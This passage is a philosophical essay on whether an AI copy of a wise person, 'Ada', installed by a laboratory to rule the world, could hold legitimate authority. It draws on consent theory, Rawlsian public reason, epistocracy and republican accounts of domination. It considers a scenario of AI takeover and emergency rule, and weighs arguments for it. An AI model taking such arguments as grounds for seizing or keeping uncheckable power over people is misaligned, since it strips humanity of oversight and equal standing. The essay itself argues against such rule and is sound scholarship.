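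Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), one of his *Essays, Moral, Political and Literary*. He grants Locke that the first governments rested on agreement, but denies that living somewhere now amounts to agreeing. Hume argues that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compares this to claiming that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, when he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. Hume adds that people who believe they owe allegiance by birth cannot be choosing it, because they don't think they have a choice.

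Hume's reply is weaker when applied to a prosperous citizen with a passport, useful skills and job offers abroad. If she stays because she likes the place, that is evidence of her preferences, though perhaps not that she has agreed to obey. The reply is stronger against tacit consent to Ada than it was against tacit consent to the governments of Hume's day. His peasant could at least have lived under another king if he had had the money, but if Ada's AI reaches everywhere, the fisherman will remain under her rule however far he sails.

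Silence sometimes expresses consent. When the chair of a committee asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed, because they knew what their silence would mean and any of them could easily have spoken. The fisherman doesn't consent by staying under Ada's rule, because nothing he could do would count as refusing. Nor does he consent by taking her compensation, which pays him for a loss he couldn't prevent. Some philosophers argue that accepting benefits creates obligations even without consent, because it's unfair to let others bear all the costs. But as Estlund notes in discussing that argument, you don't have to help run a radio station just because you sometimes enjoy listening to it.

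### What people would have agreed to

A defender might say instead that the fisherman would have agreed if the laboratory had asked him properly. *Normative Consent and Authority*, a 2018 chapter by Estlund, distinguishes two versions of this idea.

Suppose an unconscious patient is both a saxophonist and a singer, and an operation would save his singing voice but require amputating the fingers of one hand. It seems important to find out whether he would have chosen the operation, not just whether it would be better for him. The doctors look to his actual attitudes because he came close to making the choice himself.

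They do this because they can't wake him up. The fisherman is awake, so even a perfect prediction that he would have said yes is a poor excuse for not asking him. Extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected longer, is also hypothetical consent, and it is even further from the answer he would give today.

The other version depends on what anyone would agree to under specified conditions. The best-known example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary parties choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in it. A defender of Ada could claim that people who didn't know whether they would be fishermen or investors would choose her.

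The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract. In his example, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody could make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. To the philosopher Enoch, it seems hard to say what we want to say about particular cases without appealing to hypothetical consent, yet on reflection it is perplexing how such consent could make any moral difference.

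One answer to Dworkin is that an imaginary agreement can show what is reasonable even if it binds nobody. If people who didn't know their own occupations would accept closing the bay, that is some evidence that the closure is fair. Estlund reads Rawls this way, as trying to identify what is just and not to show that real people have already willed it. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the agreement is then unnecessary, because whatever makes an arrangement worthy of consent is what justifies it. Estlund replies that an arrangement's worthiness of consent may depend on other facts and still help explain why the arrangement is justified.

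Ada gains little whichever of them is right. Being reasonable is a merit of her rule, and Simmons argued that a well-run firm's merits do not give it a right over a particular client. If Bea's values are just as good, reasonable people would presumably accept her too. Ada could also fail the test, because someone who didn't know which century she would live in might well agree to good government but refuse a ruler nobody could ever replace.

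### When a refusal may be void

In Estlund's main example, Joe has survived a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells him she needs him to follow her instructions, and he refuses. Estlund assumes that refusing is wrong. But under strict consent theory, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable", because his refusal means that she has no authority over him.

Estlund thinks that consent theorists have overlooked an asymmetry. They let consent count only if it meets certain standards, but they let a refusal count however bad it is. He proposes that some refusals are void too, and argues roughly as follows:

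1. If someone validly consents to another person's authority, she comes under it.
2. If her refusal is void, her position is the same as if she had consented.
3. A refusal of authority is void if it is wrong.
4. So someone who wrongly refuses authority is under it anyway.
5. Someone whom nobody asked is also under it, if refusing would have been wrong. An invitation to consent would not have given her the power to block the authority, so she lost nothing by not getting one.

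He calls this normative consent. The third step is the most doubtful, because wrongful refusals often count. If a friend has repeatedly lent you his car and you meanly refuse to lend him yours for a trip to the cinema, he still may not take it. A refusal of sex counts whatever the reasons for it. But a flatmate who never lets you play your stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it.

Estlund admits he has no rule for sorting these cases. He suggests that people may have a stronger interest in controlling who touches them or uses their property than in avoiding duties. But a duty to pay heavy taxes can matter more to someone than a brief unwanted touch. He says the theory needs more work on this before anyone should accept it.

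A void refusal puts Joe under a duty to obey, but it doesn't permit the flight attendant to drag him down the aisle, or even to issue orders in the first place. Likewise, even if the fisherman had a duty to obey Ada, an AI would need some further justification for physically turning his boat around.

The attendant has authority only if Joe has a duty to obey even some mistaken orders. Suppose the attendant sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. The philosopher William Edmundson offers a contrasting case, in which George "Foghorn" Wilson, a man with a booming voice, starts giving orders after a crash. People should follow him because everyone can hear him, but on Estlund's view his leadership ends as soon as he directs them wrongly.

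*Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (Maring, 2022) starts from a similar scene, in which a leader seizes control of a group in a crisis and gives the right orders. The members ought to do as she says, but Maring argues that every account on which she gains authority without their agreement fails. Occam's razor is the principle that an explanation should assume no more than it needs, and the duty to help the injured already explains most of what Joe must do. It doesn't obviously explain why he should fetch the bandages when he knows that water matters more. A sceptic could reply that arguing during a rescue would itself harm the injured, so the duty to help might explain that too.

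### If only Ada could prevent a disaster

Suppose a rival AI will kill most of humanity within a month unless somebody coordinates the world's defences, and only Ada's copy can do it. She asks the fisherman to keep his boat in harbour for three weeks. He would be wrong to refuse out of pique, so if Estlund's third step holds, he has a duty to obey her, even when she makes small mistakes.

That duty covers only what it would be wrong to refuse. If Ada can avert the disaster without directing the fisherman's work and his children's schooling for the rest of his life, he may refuse to let her direct them. Similarly, a flight attendant's authority in an emergency doesn't extend to the survivors' careers. The laboratory must therefore compare Ada's rule not only with the disaster but also with narrower proposals she could have made, such as commanding the defences until a fixed date. The argument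 would support permanent rule only if nothing less could prevent the disaster, and the fisherman should be suspicious of anyone who claims that nothing less could.

The fisherman may also have reason to doubt the rest of Ada's story, because she is a stranger to him and he can't check the danger she describes. Joe, by contrast, can see the attendant's uniform and knows roughly what training it stands for.

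Estlund's imaginary community of Prejuria has no criminal courts. In one version, the church fathers meet each week and announce what people must do to whom. In another, private citizens set up a jury of six randomly chosen people for each case. Estlund argues that it would be wrong to refuse the juries' authority, because no reasonable person could doubt that they would do better than having no courts. In his view, people may refuse the church fathers' authority, even if the church fathers would in fact judge best, because a reasonable person could doubt that such a narrow group would do better than anarchy. A small laboratory's secret choice of ruler looks more like the church fathers' case than the juries'.

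In a thesis criticising Estlund's theory, Hall argues that normative consent cannot establish political authority. Hall adds that if it could, it would bind people to epistemic procedures, which are valued for reaching good decisions, rather than democratic ones. If that second claim is right, normative consent might favour Ada more than Estlund intends, at least once people had solid evidence that she judged best.

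Suppose that Bea's copy, or a committee of governments, could run the defences equally well. The fisherman could then refuse Ada and still help, by cooperating with Bea instead. Refusing Ada might become wrong again if most people had already organised around her and dividing the effort would ruin it. Estlund imagines the charity Oxfam setting up local offices around the world that tell people how much aid to contribute. He thinks it plausible that people would have to comply with their local office instead of helping as they saw fit, provided that Oxfam was reasonably effective and was either the only such organisation or the obvious one to work with.

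Ada could become the obvious choice by getting there first, or the laboratory could make her the only choice by hindering everyone else. Suppose a man sets fire to a building and locks away every hose in the village but his own. If people are inside, his neighbours should help him and follow his directions. But that doesn't give him the right to govern the village, and once the fire is out, he should answer for what he did.

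### Almost no government has consent either

Most people have never agreed to the government they live under. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and notes that attempts to solve it by counting tacit or hypothetical consent have seemed unfaithful to the idea of willing consent. A consent theorist can relax the standard, which risks counting Ada's rule as legitimate, or keep it strict and conclude that almost every existing government lacks authority over most of its subjects.

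Simmons accepts the second result. His position, philosophical anarchism, holds that most people have no general duty to obey the law simply because it is the law. It does not require anyone to abolish the state. People must still refrain from murder, and they should still drive on the same side of the road as everyone else.

A defender of Ada could argue that if Norway has no authority over Norwegians who never agreed to it, Ada is in no worse a position than Norway. As far as consent goes, that is correct, and it is a weakness in the theory, which cannot by itself explain why Ada's rule seems so much more objectionable than Norway's. Simmons can add that the two differ greatly in their merits, but then something other than consent explains the difference. The comparison still doesn't give Ada a right to rule. The laboratory could also have asked people for their consent before Ada's rule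 began, a choice modern Norwegian officials never had with their own government.

According to Estlund, Simmons allows that there might be authority without consent in one kind of case, where accepting it is necessary to carry out some other moral duty, although he doubts that such cases exist. Ada's emergency might be one. Estlund thinks that the juries of Prejuria give another reason to reject a strict consent requirement. Before there were juries, villagers might have been permitted to shut a known thief out of the tavern by force. Once a jury has acquitted him, they may not, even if he is guilty and they never agreed to the jury. If that is right, some authority arises without consent, but it belongs to a public system that people can see works tolerably well.

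### The complaint against AI developers

People already object that the companies developing advanced AI are acting without the consent of those they affect. In a 2026 column in the Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". Harris also says that the leaders of the top laboratories privately put the chance of utopia at 80% and the chance of human extinction at 20%, and are willing to take the bet. He asks, "Did they ask us?" The percentages are his account of what these leaders believe, not survey results.

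Harris objects both to imposing a risk and to deciding everyone's future, and it is possible to do one without the other. A company that builds a system that might kill everyone, but that otherwise takes orders from its users, imposes a risk without ruling anybody. Ada's copy rules everyone even if it is perfectly safe.

The two complaints also need different standards of consent. Not every risk can require unanimous agreement, since every motorist puts pedestrians in some danger without asking them. The comparison with driving does little to defend the companies, because a 20% chance of extinction is far larger and impossible to compensate for. But one person's refusal should not necessarily be enough to stop a project with a tiny risk and enormous benefits. Locke's principle about rule is stricter, because it makes no exception for rulers who are very unlikely to do harm.

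The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Since the letter requires both, its signatories apparently think the public should have a say even once scientists are satisfied, whether about the remaining risk or about the kind of future such systems would bring. But strong public support falls well short of Locke's standard, because it leaves a minority who have not consented.

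Sidley is more clearly concerned with rule. He argues that the public has a legitimate claim on how a system that shapes billions of lives is governed, a position he calls "anti-monarchy". He wants a vote, though he admits he has no idea what question voters should be asked. A vote on whether to build such a system would not settle who should direct it. A laboratory that put Ada in charge to prevent extinction might well reduce the risk Harris objects to, but it would also cut the number of people deciding everyone's future from six to one.

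## The view that a ruler must be acceptable to every reasonable standpoint

Under Locke's standard, anyone can stay outside Ada's authority by refusing it, even out of spite. The American philosopher John Rawls and his followers set a standard that sounds easier to meet. On their view, Ada could rule the fisherman without his agreement if she had a justification that no reasonable person could reject. Estlund argues that her excellence can't supply one.

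### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

Rawls holds in *Political Liberalism* that the use of political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essential parts all citizens, regarded as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. Their endorsement must rest on "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason". Mulligan quotes this principle in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015).

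The principle applies to the basic arrangements, which then determine how individual decisions are made. The fisherman may think closing the bay is a mistake and still have no complaint, if he could reasonably be expected to endorse the system that closed it. Ada would therefore not have to justify every order to everyone, but she would have to justify her appointment, because it is itself the constitution.

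Rawls expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing about religion and morality. *Making truth safe for democracy* (Estlund, 1993) lists some of the causes he gives: the evidence is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and important concepts are vague. Careful and honest people can therefore reach different conclusions, and probably only oppression would make them agree. Rawls infers that a political justification must not depend on any one contested world view. This approach, which philosophers call public reason, excludes, for instance, a law whose only defence is that the Bible demands it.

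### Three tenets

Estlund divides the argument for rule by the wise into three claims, which he calls tenets. The political philosopher Jason Brennan, who is sympathetic to epistocracy, sets them out in *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians:

1. The truth tenet: at least some political questions have correct answers.
2. The knowledge tenet: some people know more of these answers, or find them more reliably, than others do.
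3. The authority tenet: their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

Democrats have often attacked the first two tenets, but Estlund grants both. He uses "truth" in a modest sense: if sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Hardly anyone thinks that nothing is just or unjust, so hardly anyone would deny that there are truths of this kind. The knowledge tenet is compatible with human equality, because people can be equally worthy of moral regard without being equally wise. Most of us believe that some people's political judgment is much worse than others'. Estlund can therefore accept everything we have supposed about Ada.

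He rejects the authority tenet, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, because it commits the expert/boss fallacy. In the 2006 exchange with Caplan on Cato Unbound, he tests it on religion. If the tenet were true, we could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism is correct. If the Catholics were powerful enough, he adds, only they would need to decide. That is roughly what happened to the fisherman, since the laboratory decided that Ada was wise and had the power to act on that judgment.

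The difficulty remains even if you are sure of your own religion. If you think those who know should rule, you must accept that believers in the true religion ought to rule you if yours is false, even though you don't recognise them as experts.

Estlund's objection was milder in 1993. He accepted that political wisdom is a strong moral reason for holding power and denied only that it is sufficient. He directed his criticism at a fourth tenet, that enough other people can recognise the wise, and asked "Who will know the knowers?" The milder version is easier to believe because it lets Ada's wisdom count in favour of her holding power without giving her a right to rule.

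### The qualified acceptability requirement

Estlund adapts Rawls's principle, holding that nobody has authority over another person, or may legitimately coerce him, without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He prefers "qualified" to "reasonable" because the ordinary meaning of "reasonable" may seem to favour people with a rationalistic temperament.

A view can qualify even if it is mistaken, but it doesn't qualify merely because someone holds it. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), mentions people who might reject an arrangement because it does not make them king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies. Those objections probably carry no weight, and neither do those of people who think their own race has a right to rule the others. But even if the pope has direct access to God's will, an atheist who doubts it has a qualified view.

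The requirement is stricter than it sounds, because a single qualified objection defeats a justification even if the objection is incorrect. Since the objection also need not be one that anyone currently holds, Estlund does not think universal acceptance would be enough.

In an example from 1993, you might reasonably think that a friend is well, but not after learning that he feels ill, because he is the authority on how he feels. Ada would need similar standing on how to run the world, so that anyone who knew her verdict on the bay and still disagreed would have to be unreasonable. Few of us would grant any human being's moral judgment that standing. Viehoff asked whether the fisherman could reliably pick out an expert, but Estlund's objection holds even if most people can identify Ada correctly, so long as some reasonable person might not.

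### Biases that nobody has identified

Perhaps a public test of wisdom could replace the laboratory's opinion. Estlund examines the most plausible scheme of this kind, John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated citizens extra votes. He accepts that a better-educated population tends, other things equal, to rule more wisely, but it doesn't follow that the educated part of a population would rule the whole more wisely. His "demographic objection" is that educated people may be disproportionately rich, white or male, and the resulting biases may outweigh the benefits of their education.

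A defender of Mill could give the extra votes to a sample of educated people that matches the population in race, class and sex. If a doubter brings up religion, the defender can correct for that too. The doubter might next suspect that the sample contains too many racists, though no realistic survey could establish this. Finally, the doubter might say only that some damaging trait could be more common among educated people, without claiming to know which. Estlund imagines that educated people are, unknown to anyone, more sexually frustrated than others, and rule with an irrational puritanism. Given the history of governments that privileged some citizens over others, he thinks this last worry need not be crazy or malicious, and if it isn't, it is enough to defeat the scheme.

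Suppose the laboratory chose Ada from ten thousand candidates because she scored highest on a test of moral judgment. Whoever wrote the questions and marked the answers may have rewarded people who think as they do. The test may also have selected for a trait nobody intended, such as the calm of a person who has never been short of money.

Mill's defender can adjust a sample of a thousand voters to include fishermen and investors in the right proportions, but nobody can adjust Ada in this way, because she has one upbringing and one set of experiences. Choosing her by lot would not help. Estlund notes that a random group will not favour any particular set of interests if it is large enough, but one person is not. Consulting several copies of her would not help much either, since they would share her blind spots.

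Estlund also takes up a point from Aristotle. The best performer on a test would normally do worse alone than working with the next few, even though including them lowers the group's average ability. So even if Ada is wiser than Bea, the two may well rule better together. Aristotle made an exception for someone so superior that consulting others would gain nothing. Thinking a thousand times faster than anyone else would not by itself make a copy that person, because a faster copy might be no wiser and only reach the same mistakes sooner.

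Estlund thinks that democracy passes his test. He believes that people with very different outlooks can all accept that public discussion followed by a vote tends to produce better decisions than a coin toss. Other methods may be more accurate, but he rules out any that depend on a disputable claim about who is wise.

### The charge of circularity

Caplan thought that "because I know best", if true, is a better justification for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also observed that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of economists with the power to review laws would. In *On Bosses*, published in Cato Unbound, Estlund agrees that majorities boss people and that some bosses are legitimate. He argues only that knowing best is not enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

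Caplan's more serious objection on Cato Unbound is that the requirement is close to circular. If popularity decides which views are reasonable, then a ruler acceptable to all reasonable people is just a popular one, and democracy is legitimate by definition. If popularity doesn't decide it, many of the public's views may be unreasonable. Caplan considers the average American's economic views "at least moderately crazy and vicious", and he asks how wrong a majority can be before Estlund would call it too unreasonable to rule.

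Estlund can answer the first part, because he disqualifies views for their content and would presumably disqualify Nazis even where they were the majority. He has no good answer to the second, since he offers no general account of which views qualify. But Caplan's point would support rule by a panel of economists more than rule by Ada. If everyone who underestimates the benefits of foreign trade lost their say, many people would remain, including most economists, and plenty of them could doubt that Ada knows best. Caplan's answer also works only for someone who can give it accurately, and these people would dispute whether Ada can.

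Estlund's requirement faces another, more serious circularity problem. He holds that the requirement must meet its own standard, so it fails if any qualified view rejects it. Arneson's view, that power should go wherever it does the most good, seems to reject it, and Arneson is neither crazy nor vicious. Estlund says that no qualified view rejects the requirement, which would mean disqualifying Arneson's on this point. He also admits that he gives little positive argument for the requirement, but answers the main objections and adopts it provisionally to see what theory results. Ada's defender would therefore do better to deny the requirement than to claim that she meets it.

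### Incompetence as a bar to ruling

Brennan agrees that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others. A nutritionist may not force him to follow a diet, and nobody may make him listen to an album, even with indisputable proof that he would love it. He replaces the authority tenet with an "anti-authority tenet", under which a society may justly deny power over others to anyone whose political views are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable. Caplan quotes this argument in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* and calls it much clearer and more convincing than his own treatment.

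Brennan, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), argues that citizens have a right to competent rule and that universal suffrage violates it. This is a good argument, though a limited one. A passenger can object to a drunk helmsman without claiming that he himself should steer. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote also seems to fail the qualified acceptability requirement, but he thinks it less unjust than letting everyone vote.

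To restrict an electorate, Brennan only needs to exclude people below some level of competence. If a test excluded three-quarters of the world's eight billion people, two billion would pass, and the anti-authority tenet would give no reason to prefer Ada to any of the others. Calling her the best of the two billion wouldn't help, because that is a claim to expertise, and Brennan has agreed that expertise isn't enough. If the laboratory argued that only Ada is competent to direct a transformative AI, the tenet would still only bar other people from ruling. Brennan himself says that it leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power.

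Brennan doesn't want a philosopher king either. He thinks one would rule better than a democracy, but that none is available, because governing is too difficult for one person and such a powerful office would attract people who would abuse it. An AI might make governing easier for Ada, but it would also make the office more attractive to the wrong people. The forms of epistocracy that Brennan lists on Bleeding Heart Libertarians involve many more people. In one, a lottery selects thousands of citizens, who may vote only after completing competence-building exercises. In another, a body of qualified people can veto laws that a democratic assembly has passed. This is closest to the version of the proposal in which Ada has only a veto, but Brennan gives the veto to a group and leaves lawmaking to everyone else.

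### Whether democracy passes the same test

Mulligan grants that education might carry hidden biases, but he asks why only epistocrats should have to worry about them. He proposes a "viability constraint," under which an objection to one political arrangement is unsound if it rules out every plausible arrangement. He then raises the demographic objection against democracy.

One reason for trusting large electorates is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Mulligan compares a despot who is right 98% of the time with voters who are each right 52% of the time. On these assumptions, a majority vote is more reliable than the despot once there are more than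 2,633 voters, so a small town would choose better than Ada even if she were right 98% of the time.

Real voters influence one another and make the same mistakes, so the theorem may not apply to them. Mulligan cites Caplan's finding that the public underestimates the economic benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, and studies indicating that racism cost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008. If it is reasonable to suspect that hidden biases cancel the benefits of education, it is also reasonable to suspect that these known biases cancel the benefits of having many voters.

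Estlund anticipates this. He argues that majority rule subjects people to the majority in each decision, but unequal suffrage also makes some people formally and permanently subject to certain others. He thinks this additional relationship needs its own justification, and that the default is to do without it. Mulligan replies that government agencies already make binding rules with little control by the people who must obey them. He also thinks that if coercion is what needs justifying, the natural default is no government.

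Mulligan's reply works better for Mill's extra votes than for Ada. Americans who dislike an agency's rules can at least vote for the president who chooses its head, but the fisherman is subject to one particular person in every matter, perhaps forever. His objection also passes Mulligan's viability constraint, because it doesn't rule out democracy, or even a restricted electorate whose members come and go.

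If the test did rule out every arrangement, Mulligan sees three options: accept anarchism, abandon public reason, or find a better definition of "reasonable". He favours a better definition, under which an objection would need some evidence. Ada's doubters could provide that. Unchecked rulers have a poor record, and the laboratory's secrecy prevented anyone from checking whether she is different.

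Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), rejects objections based on unknown biases for a similar reason. Voting must be either equal or unequal, and someone who opposes unequal voting because it might hide an unknown bias has as much reason to oppose equal voting. The argument is sound when the only two options have the same defect. But there are many alternatives to Ada, and most would not make everyone dependent on one person's blind spots.

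He also complains that Estlund overlooks milder kinds of epistocracy. For example, judges' votes might count for more on criminal justice, and teachers' votes on education. Then the fisherman might have extra votes on matters concerning the bay, and Ada might have none.

Another of Estlund's cases is more useful to Ada's defenders. In a country where almost everyone is a Nazi, his requirement would not prevent a few decent citizens from ruling, because Nazi objections do not count. If only one citizen were decent, it would not prevent that citizen from ruling alone. But Ada could use this argument only if nobody else in the world held a qualified view, because even one other decent person could object to her.

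Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless agrees that greater expertise does not automatically bring authority, because the options open to a government can depend on who governs. Ada might set the best possible fishing quota, but half the crews might ignore it because nobody consulted them. An elected council might save more fish with a slightly worse quota that nearly all the crews observe. This is a good argument against rule by ordinary experts. It weakens as Ada's AI becomes able to enforce her decisions without anyone's cooperation, although that ability would hardly make her rule more acceptable to the fisherman.

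### Who is qualified when the ruled are the whole world

Rawls had modern democracies in mind, where he thought people shared some political values despite their religious differences. The world's population shares fewer such values. Estlund leaves it largely open which views count as qualified, and an answer that seems obvious in one country may look partisan elsewhere.

Suppose a view qualifies only if it accepts that all people are free and equal. This would exclude the view that men should rule women, and Estlund would presumably accept that, since he gives no weight to a desire to subordinate others. A harder case is a villager who sincerely believes that everyone, himself included, should defer to religious scholars. If his view doesn't count, the justification offered to the whole world is addressed only to people who are already liberals. He could fairly ask how this differs from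 a Catholic government that counts only Catholic opinions.

Suppose instead that every sincere and thoughtful view counts as reasonable. Ada would fail, but so might every alternative. A small nation could reasonably object to a world parliament in which it would lose every important vote. Even a ban on transformative AI would have to be enforced, and someone with a disease the AI might cure could reasonably object.

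Lippert-Rasmussen also raises the question of whether views qualify by a fixed standard or by comparison with the other views present. On a comparative standard, the fisherman's opinions might qualify in his own country but stop qualifying once Ada's subjects included millions of better-informed people, even though his opinions had not changed. A fixed standard avoids this problem, but somebody would have to apply it to eight billion people. Ada's copy could not settle whose views qualify, because people who doubt her judgment would also doubt her judgment on that question.

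A country that rejects a proposed constitution usually still has its old one, but there is no world government to fall back on. If no proposal passes, Estlund's default is therefore that nobody has authority over everyone. Ada's defenders will say that this is intolerable if a rival laboratory is about to finish something dangerous. Normative consent might then create authority that people never agreed to, as it did for the juries of Prejuria. But *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) requires that all qualified points of view be able to agree that such an arrangement works decently. An emergency committee drawn from many countries might meet that condition more easily than Ada, even if every member were less wise than she is, because nobody would have to believe that any member was the wisest person alive.

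## The view that even a kind master wrongs those he rules

Ada would pass Estlund's test if her wisdom were so obvious that no reasonable person could doubt it. Several philosophers would still object to her position, because their complaint is about her relationship to the fisherman rather than the quality of her judgment.

### The slave with a kindly master

Some Roman slaves had gentle masters who let them do much as they liked. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, the political philosopher Philip Pettit uses their case to explain an old idea of freedom. For the Romans, being free meant having no boss, so a slave with a kind master was still not free. Philosophers call this tradition republican, after the Roman Republic.

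Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts his definition of domination with a single choice, such as the fisherman's choice between fishing in the bay, fishing further out and staying at home. Someone interferes with that choice if she removes an option, penalizes it, deceives him about it, or credibly threatens to do so. She dominates him if she has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not she ever uses it. In Pettit's example, an employer could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so she speaks freely only because he permits it.

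Republicans traditionally call such a power arbitrary, meaning that nothing checks it except the holder's own will. Ada's power to close the bay can be arbitrary even if she has excellent reasons for closing it.

Her goodness makes it very unlikely that she will ever take the fisherman's house, but if she decided to take it, the AI would do so, however kind she is. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique of Pettit, Simpson (2017) points out that on this view even a sincere belief that interfering would be wrong is not enough to prevent domination. People sometimes act against their beliefs out of weakness or malice, so the check has to come from outside. But interference on your own terms does not dominate you. Simpson imagines giving a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and making her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. She does not dominate him when she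 makes him wait, because he arranged it.

Pettit is concerned with power over basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing your own affairs, rather than every trivial power one person has over another. He suggests that people have enough protection in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A brave fisherman might look Ada's copy in the eye anyway, but he would have good reason to be careful, because his boat and his children's schooling depend on the copy staying as she is.

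All of this can be true without the fisherman knowing it. Pettit holds that a person can learn only afterwards that he was in someone else's power. So the copy dominated the fisherman during the weeks before his order arrived, when he had noticed nothing.

A government also has enormous power over people, and Pettit thinks it can avoid dominating them if they jointly control it. It must let them leave. Independent courts and general laws must stop it from picking on individuals, and elections, lawsuits and protests must limit its choice of laws. Such a government should pass what he calls the tough-luck test. If the state builds a prison behind your house, you should have reason to think that you were unlucky, and that the system would have produced the same decision even if nobody in office had anything against you. The fisherman can't think this about the order on the bay, because it depends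 only on Ada's judgment. He can be confident that she bears him no ill will, but only because of her character.

Giving Ada only a veto narrows her power without making it less arbitrary. Pettit says lifesavers on a beach would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Ada's veto would cover only what people need the AI for, but in a world rebuilt around transformative AI, those needs might include most jobs and most medicine.

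### Whether possible coalitions dominate everyone

Simpson argues that on Pettit's definition nobody could ever be free. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could do it alone. If one is eager to attack and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against him, instead of one, before he was in danger. Simpson thinks the slave is still at their mercy and still has reason to keep them well disposed towards him.

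His real-life case is a Dalit, a member of a group the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for doing this. Suppose every villager now sincerely rejects caste. The man at the well is safe, but only because of what the villagers believe, and Pettit holds that a purely inner restraint is not enough. The same is true of anyone who lives among people who could join forces against him.

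Pettit can't easily deny that groups have such powers, because his own theory relies on one. It holds that a government ultimately can't dominate its citizens because they can resist it together, which none of them could do alone. Simpson therefore offers a dilemma. If people who have not yet organised already have a joint power, the citizens can check the state, but they also dominate every individual among them. If they have no such power, the state dominates everyone.

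Kolodny, a political philosopher, presses a similar objection, and Pettit answers both critics. He argues that you are dominated only if an agent that could interfere with you already exists, not if one might merely come into being. A café full of hostile racists dominates a customer if each of them knows that the others would back him up, but a crowd of strangers who have never thought of combining does not. Citizens who check their government are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting and going to court, but no plan for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

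Kolodny replies that the people could simply stop restraining the state and let it attack a victim for them. Pettit answers that having a plan for restraining the state doesn't mean having a plan for ceasing to restrain it. This is convincing for strangers in a crowd, but less so for a majority with old grudges and a long history of acting on them. Pettit can say that such a majority poses a danger and does not yet dominate anyone, though that distinction might not comfort a potential victim much.

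Ada's copy is a single agent that already has the power and knows it, so it dominates the fisherman on Pettit's definition, whatever we say about coalitions. But Simpson also concludes that everyone's freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue. If that is right, a defender can say that the fisherman relies on Ada's decency just as he has always relied on his neighbours'.

The comparison leaves out how many people would have to turn hostile. Suppose each of Simpson's three masters has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of them do is about 3 in 10,000, whereas a single master with full power and the same 1% chance would be dangerous 1 time in 100. Real neighbours are not independent, because hatred spreads, and Ada may be far more reliable than any of them. But neighbours can restrain one another, while nobody can restrain Ada. So even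 if Simpson is right, the fisherman has reason to object to relying on one person's goodwill with no other protection.

### Standing below another person

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) looks to social equality to justify democracy. He rejects the justifications that it gives people what they want or that it amounts to governing oneself. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much political thinking depends on claims against inferiority, meaning claims that nobody should stand above or below anyone else.

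Kolodny agrees with Pettit about which cases are objectionable but thinks Pettit misdescribes what is wrong with them. Kolodny thinks the slave's complaint is that another person ranks above him, not merely that he is exposed to someone's will. A difference in power is objectionable when nothing tempers it, and matters less if it is brief, confined to one area of life or easy to escape, or if the two people are otherwise equals. Most of these conditions hold for a pilot's power over passengers, but not for Ada's power.

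States are hard to escape too, so Kolodny adds further conditions for them. As Pettit summarises them, officials' power should rest on impersonal reasons and they should use it only for such reasons, their decisions should apply to them too, and they should answer to the public. Everyone should also have an equal opportunity to influence what they decide. Ada easily meets the conditions about reasons. But her copy's decisions don't apply to it, since it doesn't fish and will never have to leave a bay, and it answers to nobody.

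Equal influence would address the complaint even though it would give the fisherman almost no control. If all eight billion people could vote on the AI's instructions, his own vote would make almost no difference, and he might still lose the bay. But he couldn't point to any individual and say that the decision was hers rather than his. Choosing Ada by a fair lottery wouldn't achieve this, because she would have all the influence after the draw, even though everyone had the same chance of being chosen. Giving one person a veto has a similar defect, since only that person could refuse what anyone proposed.

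Suppose Ada's copy, uneasy about its position, decides to hold worldwide votes and always follow the result. Kolodny allows that equal influence can rest on powerful people's disposition to respect it, so he could say that the copy no longer stands above anyone. Pettit would say that it still dominates everyone, because it could stop holding the votes at any time. He draws the same contrast using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards Nora and perhaps regretted having that power, she would have no complaint on Kolodny's view, whereas on Pettit's own view she would still need a change in the law.

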